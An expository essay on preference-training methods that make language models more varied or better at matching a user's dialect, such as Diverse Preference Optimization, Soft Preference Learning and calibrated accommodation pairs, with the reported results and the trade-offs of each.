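DPO usually contrasts the highest-scoring answer in a batch with the lowest-scoring one. In *Diverse Preference Optimization*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) keep the DPO objective but choose the pairs differently. They sample many answers to a prompt, score them with a reward model, and select a high-scoring group and a low-scoring group. The winner is the most unusual answer in the high-scoring group, and the loser is the most common answer in the low-scoring group. If the scores run from 0 to 10 and the threshold is 30%, the winner is the most unusual answer that scores at least 7, and the loser is the most common one that scores 3 or less.

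They first asked Llama 3.1 to invent a random person with a first name, a birthplace and a job. More than 10% of these people were named Astrid. The researchers then generated 10,000 people with each model and counted how many of the names, cities and jobs were distinct. On average, 24% were distinct for the original model, 9% after DPO and 54% after the new method, when both methods trained on fresh answers throughout. Names repeat in any real population, so the most varied list isn't necessarily the most lifelike, but a model that uses Astrid this often is clearly too narrow.

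The trade-off between variety and quality was clearer in writing tasks. When models listed five words for a story with a given title, the new method produced 74.6% more distinct words than DPO, but a reward model scored its lists 6.4% lower. The original Llama model then wrote full stories from these lists. With a threshold of 10%, sixteen stories contained 737 distinct words, compared with 708 for DPO, at nearly the same quality score. A threshold of 50% raised the count to 921, but the score fell below that of stories written from the original model's own lists. No threshold beat those stories on both word count and quality. Word counts are also a poor measure of variety in plot, since the Olmo models used more varied words while their stories became more alike.

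This method could in principle favour regional forms because they are rare. But it picks winners only from answers that score near the top. If a reward model scores dialect low enough, as the models that Mire and colleagues tested might, a dialect answer will never be in that group.

Sinha and colleagues counter the head start that frequent answers get in training by dividing each answer's reward by its frequency:

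adjusted reward = *r* / max(*f*, ε),

where *f* is the outcome's share of a batch of answers to one prompt, and ε is a floor that stops very rare outcomes from earning enormous rewards. Suppose a model writes *auto* in eight of sixteen answers, *carro* in six and *coche* in two, and each word earns 1. Without the floor, the adjusted rewards are 2, 2.67 and 8, so the two answers with *coche* together earn as much as the eight with *auto*. With a floor of 0.2, *coche* earns 5.

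In theory, training then makes each outcome's probability proportional to its reward. Three equally rewarded words would each appear a third of the time, even if speakers use one of them far more than the others. A KL penalty would pull these proportions back towards the starting model's.

On HypoSpace, a set of puzzles that each have many valid solutions, the share of valid solutions that the model found rose from 16% to 44% for causal graphs, from 32% to 90% for three-dimensional structures, and from under 10% to 61% for logical rules. The results depend heavily on the settings, however, and the figure for causal graphs ranged from 18% to 44% depending on the batch size and the floor.

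Prose would be a harder test because, although a program can tell whether two graphs are identical, somebody has to decide whether the same advice with *carro* and with *coche* counts as one outcome or two. The method also needs rewards with a meaningful zero. In ordinary RLHF, adding 100 to every score from a preference-based reward model makes no difference, because only the differences between scores matter. If probabilities are proportional to rewards, the same change would make a terrible answer almost as likely as an excellent one. Sinha and colleagues warn that more diversity can preserve undesirable answers that the reward doesn't penalise enough.

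### Giving minorities a share

Slocum and colleagues split the KL penalty into its two parts and give each its own coefficient, in a method called Soft Preference Learning. The model maximises

E[*r*(*y*)] + α · *H*(π) − β · *H*(π, π₀).

*H*(π) is the entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability widely. *H*(π, π₀) is the cross-entropy, which is high when the model gives answers that the starting model considered unlikely. The best possible model is proportional to

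π₀(*y*)^(β/α) · exp(*r*(*y*)/α),

which is the standard solution when α equals β.

The starting model uses a word only 10% of the time, although 60% of raters prefer it. Training with a single coefficient of 1 raises the word's use to just 14%. With α at 1 and β at 0.1, the starting model's habit matters much less and the figure rises to 55%, close to the 60% of raters who prefer it.

That is the theory at α = 1. In practice, Slocum and colleagues got their best results somewhere between α = β and α = 1, because quality falls as α rises. This limits how much the method helps minorities. In the survey on inequality, suppose β is 0.1 and the starting model treats the four proposals equally. The 55% majority still gets about 99% of the answers if α is twice β, and 88% if α is four times β. A moderate setting may therefore make stories noticeably more varied while minority opinions remain rare.

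The stories do become more varied. A DPO model asked for two sentences about a doctor and a close relative kept naming the doctor Amelia. Users can try to fix this by raising the temperature, which makes the probabilities of the possible next tokens more even, but at 1.4 the sentences began to break up into non-words. With α at twice β, the doctors' names varied and the text stayed mostly readable, though one sample story mentions a Brenden without explaining who he is.

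In mathematics, this trade is worth making when a program can check many varied attempts at a hard problem. On hard school problems, with 128 attempts at each, the new method beat DPO by 10%, and it needed only 84 attempts to match DPO's result. DPO did better on easy and medium problems, where the most likely approach is usually right. A student who asks only once would often be better served by DPO.

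Stance-distribution matching, the method Dierking and colleagues propose, has the developer choose the shares in advance. It adds a penalty, with weight λ, for the distance between the mix of viewpoints in the model's answers and a target mix *q*. If ordinary RLHF would give a viewpoint the share *p*, its new share is proportional to

*p*^(1−*a*) · *q*^*a*, with *a* = λ/(λ + β).

If RLHF would produce a 98/2 split and the target is 50/50, setting λ equal to β gives 88/12, and setting it to nine times β gives about 60/40.

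The penalty affects only how often each viewpoint appears, so it would protect minority viewpoints without producing varied samples. Within a viewpoint, answers keep the proportions RLHF would give them. A model could therefore express two opposing views equally often and still use the same answer for each view every time.

Estimating the mix separately for every prompt would take too many answers, so Dierking and colleagues pool answers to all prompts where a given value matters. One judge model picks out those prompts, and another places each answer on a seven-point scale between the value's two sides. In two preliminary runs, they rewarded one side of one cultural value while steering a different cultural value towards a target. The reward still worked, and in one run the probability of the rewarded side rose from 43% to 97%. The distance from the target fell from 0.58 to 0.24 for attitudes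 to hierarchy and from 1.12 to 0.67 for individualism.

Most of the improvement on individualism came from a fall in neutral answers, from 24% to 14%, because the target gave neutrality no share. Pooling answers across questions also means that a model could meet a 50/50 target by favouring the individual in every question about work and the group in every question about family, without ever showing anyone both sides of a question. The runs didn't test whether users could still steer the model towards a particular view.

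### Matching the user without overdoing it

None of these methods takes account of how the user writes. Kou and colleagues, who had measured how post-training makes replies more standard, tried to reverse the change with preference data. They took the smallest Olmo 2 model after SFT and repeated its DPO stage on 120,000 of the original preference pairs, plus new pairs with requests in African American English or Singlish. In each new pair, the preferred reply was the model's own reply rewritten by a program in the user's variety, and the rejected reply was the standard original.

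They added 1,000, 5,000 and then 20,000 such pairs, and the replies matched users no better than those of control models trained on the same number of extra standard pairs. With 60,000, a third of all the training pairs, matching rose in all four training runs, by an average of 0.043 on a scale where 1 would mean that replies differ as much as the requests do. The researchers measured this on dialect features left out of the new pairs, so the model hadn't just memorised a list of forms.

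But replies to Standard English users, who hadn't used dialect, also gained between 0.1 and 1.1 dialect features per 100 words, depending on the run. In one run, replies to Singlish speakers contained more than nine times as many of the trained features as their requests. Replies to African American English speakers contained less than half as many as their requests.

The one-sided design probably explains most of this. The dialect reply was preferred in every added pair, so a model could fit the data by using more dialect with everybody. No pair showed dialect being unwelcome or overdone.

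Calibrated accommodation pairs (CAP) supply those examples. The 60,000 new pairs now teach three comparisons:

- For a dialect request, a reply with roughly the user's own density of dialect features beats a standard reply (30,000 pairs).
- For a dialect request, the same reply beats one with dialect features in every sentence (15,000 pairs).
- For a Standard English request, a standard reply beats one full of dialect (15,000 pairs).

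A Spanish version might reuse the example of the driver with the burst tyre. If he wrote with *vos*, a reply with *poné las balizas* would be preferred to one with the *tú* form *pon*, and to one that put *che* in every sentence. If a driver wrote with *tú*, the *tú* reply would be preferred.

The table shows the results as differences from the control models, except in the Singlish column. The first one-sided pairs came from a program with a formatting fault, so Kou and colleagues rebuilt them with the CAP program for a fairer test.

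| Added pairs | Matching on untrained features | Dialect per 100 words, to Standard English users | Singlish in replies, relative to the user | Dialect per 100 words, after a request for Standard English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided, original | 0.043 | 0.56 | 2.6 times | 0.95 |
| One-sided, rebuilt | 0.201 | 0.38 | 10.4 times | 2.42 |
| Calibrated | 0.173 | 0.00 | 0.8 times | 0.68 |

Compared with the rebuilt pairs, calibration reduced matching slightly but removed nearly all the unwanted dialect. Scores for instruction following and grade-school mathematics didn't fall.

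To find out which pairs mattered, the researchers removed one kind at a time. Without the pairs against excessive dialect, matching rose to 0.583, but the model used over seven dialect features per 100 words even when the user asked for Standard English. Without the pairs for Standard English users, matching barely rose (0.008). This is surprising because the standard reply is preferred in all of those pairs. Perhaps the remaining pairs pushed the model towards more and less dialect at once, and it learned to connect dialect with the request only from the contrast between users.

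SFT on the same dialect replies didn't work either. It left matching unchanged and lowered instruction following by 5.9 points. The preference comparison was essential, even though DPO on ordinary data makes these models match their users less. The loss of matching evidently depends on which answers the data compare, not only on the method.

CAP met only two of the five criteria that Kou and colleagues had set in advance, those for matching on untrained features and for instruction following. Its replies to African American English speakers had only 17% of the users' density of trained features, about the same as with the original one-sided pairs. When the researchers varied the amount of Singlish in a request, the replies changed by only about a fifth as much. On Qwen3-8B, a larger model, calibrated pairs raised matching by 0.017, just short of the required 0.02, while one-sided pairs raised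 it by 0.154. CAP is so far better at preventing excess than at producing a close match, and the main evidence comes from three training runs of one small model.

### Should a model answer in the user's dialect?

Imitating a dialect can stereotype its speakers, even when the amount of dialect is right. Kou and colleagues had a panel of annotators with doctoral-level training read 40 replies from the Qwen model, and the panel found none exaggerated. But half of those replies came from the one-sided version, so the check doesn't show that calibration helped. Speakers of the variety are best placed to judge, and they would need to read whole replies instead of counting forms.

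Some speakers wouldn't want such replies even if they were perfect, because familiar speech from a stranger can sound presumptuous. The Andalusian students who wanted northern Spanish on the national news might want it from an assistant too. Kou and colleagues cite work by Sandoval and others in which Black American participants wanted a choice, and conclude that a variety's speakers should make the decision.

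That conclusion seems right, but it requires controls that work. A woman might ask in African American English for help with a formal complaint, and she would need a way to turn the dialect off. CAP failed here, because some dialect remained after an explicit request for Standard English. With a visible setting, the model wouldn't have to guess what she wants from how she writes, and a developer could remind users that the setting exists. Training would still matter, since a setting is useful only if the model can write the variety well and stop when told to.

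Choosing target shares is just as contentious. A developer using stance-distribution matching could copy the spread of opinion in one country, among the assistant's users or worldwide, or give every view an equal share. Each option favours somebody, much as Ávila's rule of using the most common word favours Mexico. Soft Preference Learning follows the raters' votes, but the developer still decides who the raters are. CAP takes its target from the user's own message, though the developer decides which features count as dialect.

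Matching answers to the share of people who hold each view is also the wrong remedy for factual errors. If a tenth of people believe that a car with a burst tyre should brake hard, a model shouldn't give that advice in a tenth of its answers. Dierking and colleagues apply their penalty only to prompts where several perspectives are reasonable, so a person or a judge model has to separate disagreement from error.

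Diversity need not make a model less reliable. On two multiple-choice tests, Slocum and colleagues found that raising α slightly above β improved both accuracy and calibration, the match between the model's confidence and its success rate. The risk to reliability grows at higher values of α and in answers that people use only once. Developers could limit it by choosing which features may vary. The two versions in a one-sided pair differed only in dialect, so the driver got the same advice with *poné* or *pon*. A method that favours unusual answers may change the advice itself, and a novel suggestion about braking would not be acceptable.

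### The cost compared with several dubs

For each film, a studio that adds a version has to pay for another adaptation, cast and recording. Disney hasn't published what its four versions cost, but much of that expense must have grown with the number of versions. Once a developer has trained a single language model to use both forms, answering an Argentine with *vos* costs about as much as answering a Mexican with *tú*.

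The research also used a modest amount of computing, at least 298 GPU-hours according to Kou and colleagues, though they retrained only small models. Varieties outside the new pairs benefited somewhat too, with matching for Nigerian Pidgin and Appalachian English rising by an average of 0.150. The Appalachian result is partly expected, because that variety shares features with African American English. By contrast, a studio that has recorded an Argentine dub still has to record all of a Chilean one.

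For each new variety, a developer also needs examples, a list of its features and speakers who can say when a reply sounds wrong. CAP used a third of the preference data for two varieties, and nobody has tested whether a smaller share would be enough or how well the method would work with twenty national varieties of Spanish.

Checking the results may be the largest continuing expense. A dubbing director can listen to every line before a film opens, but a developer can read only a tiny fraction of an assistant's replies and has to rely on automatic counts for the rest. Those counts can be inaccurate. The annotators confirmed only six of the 14 ordinary replies in which the program had detected a dialect feature.
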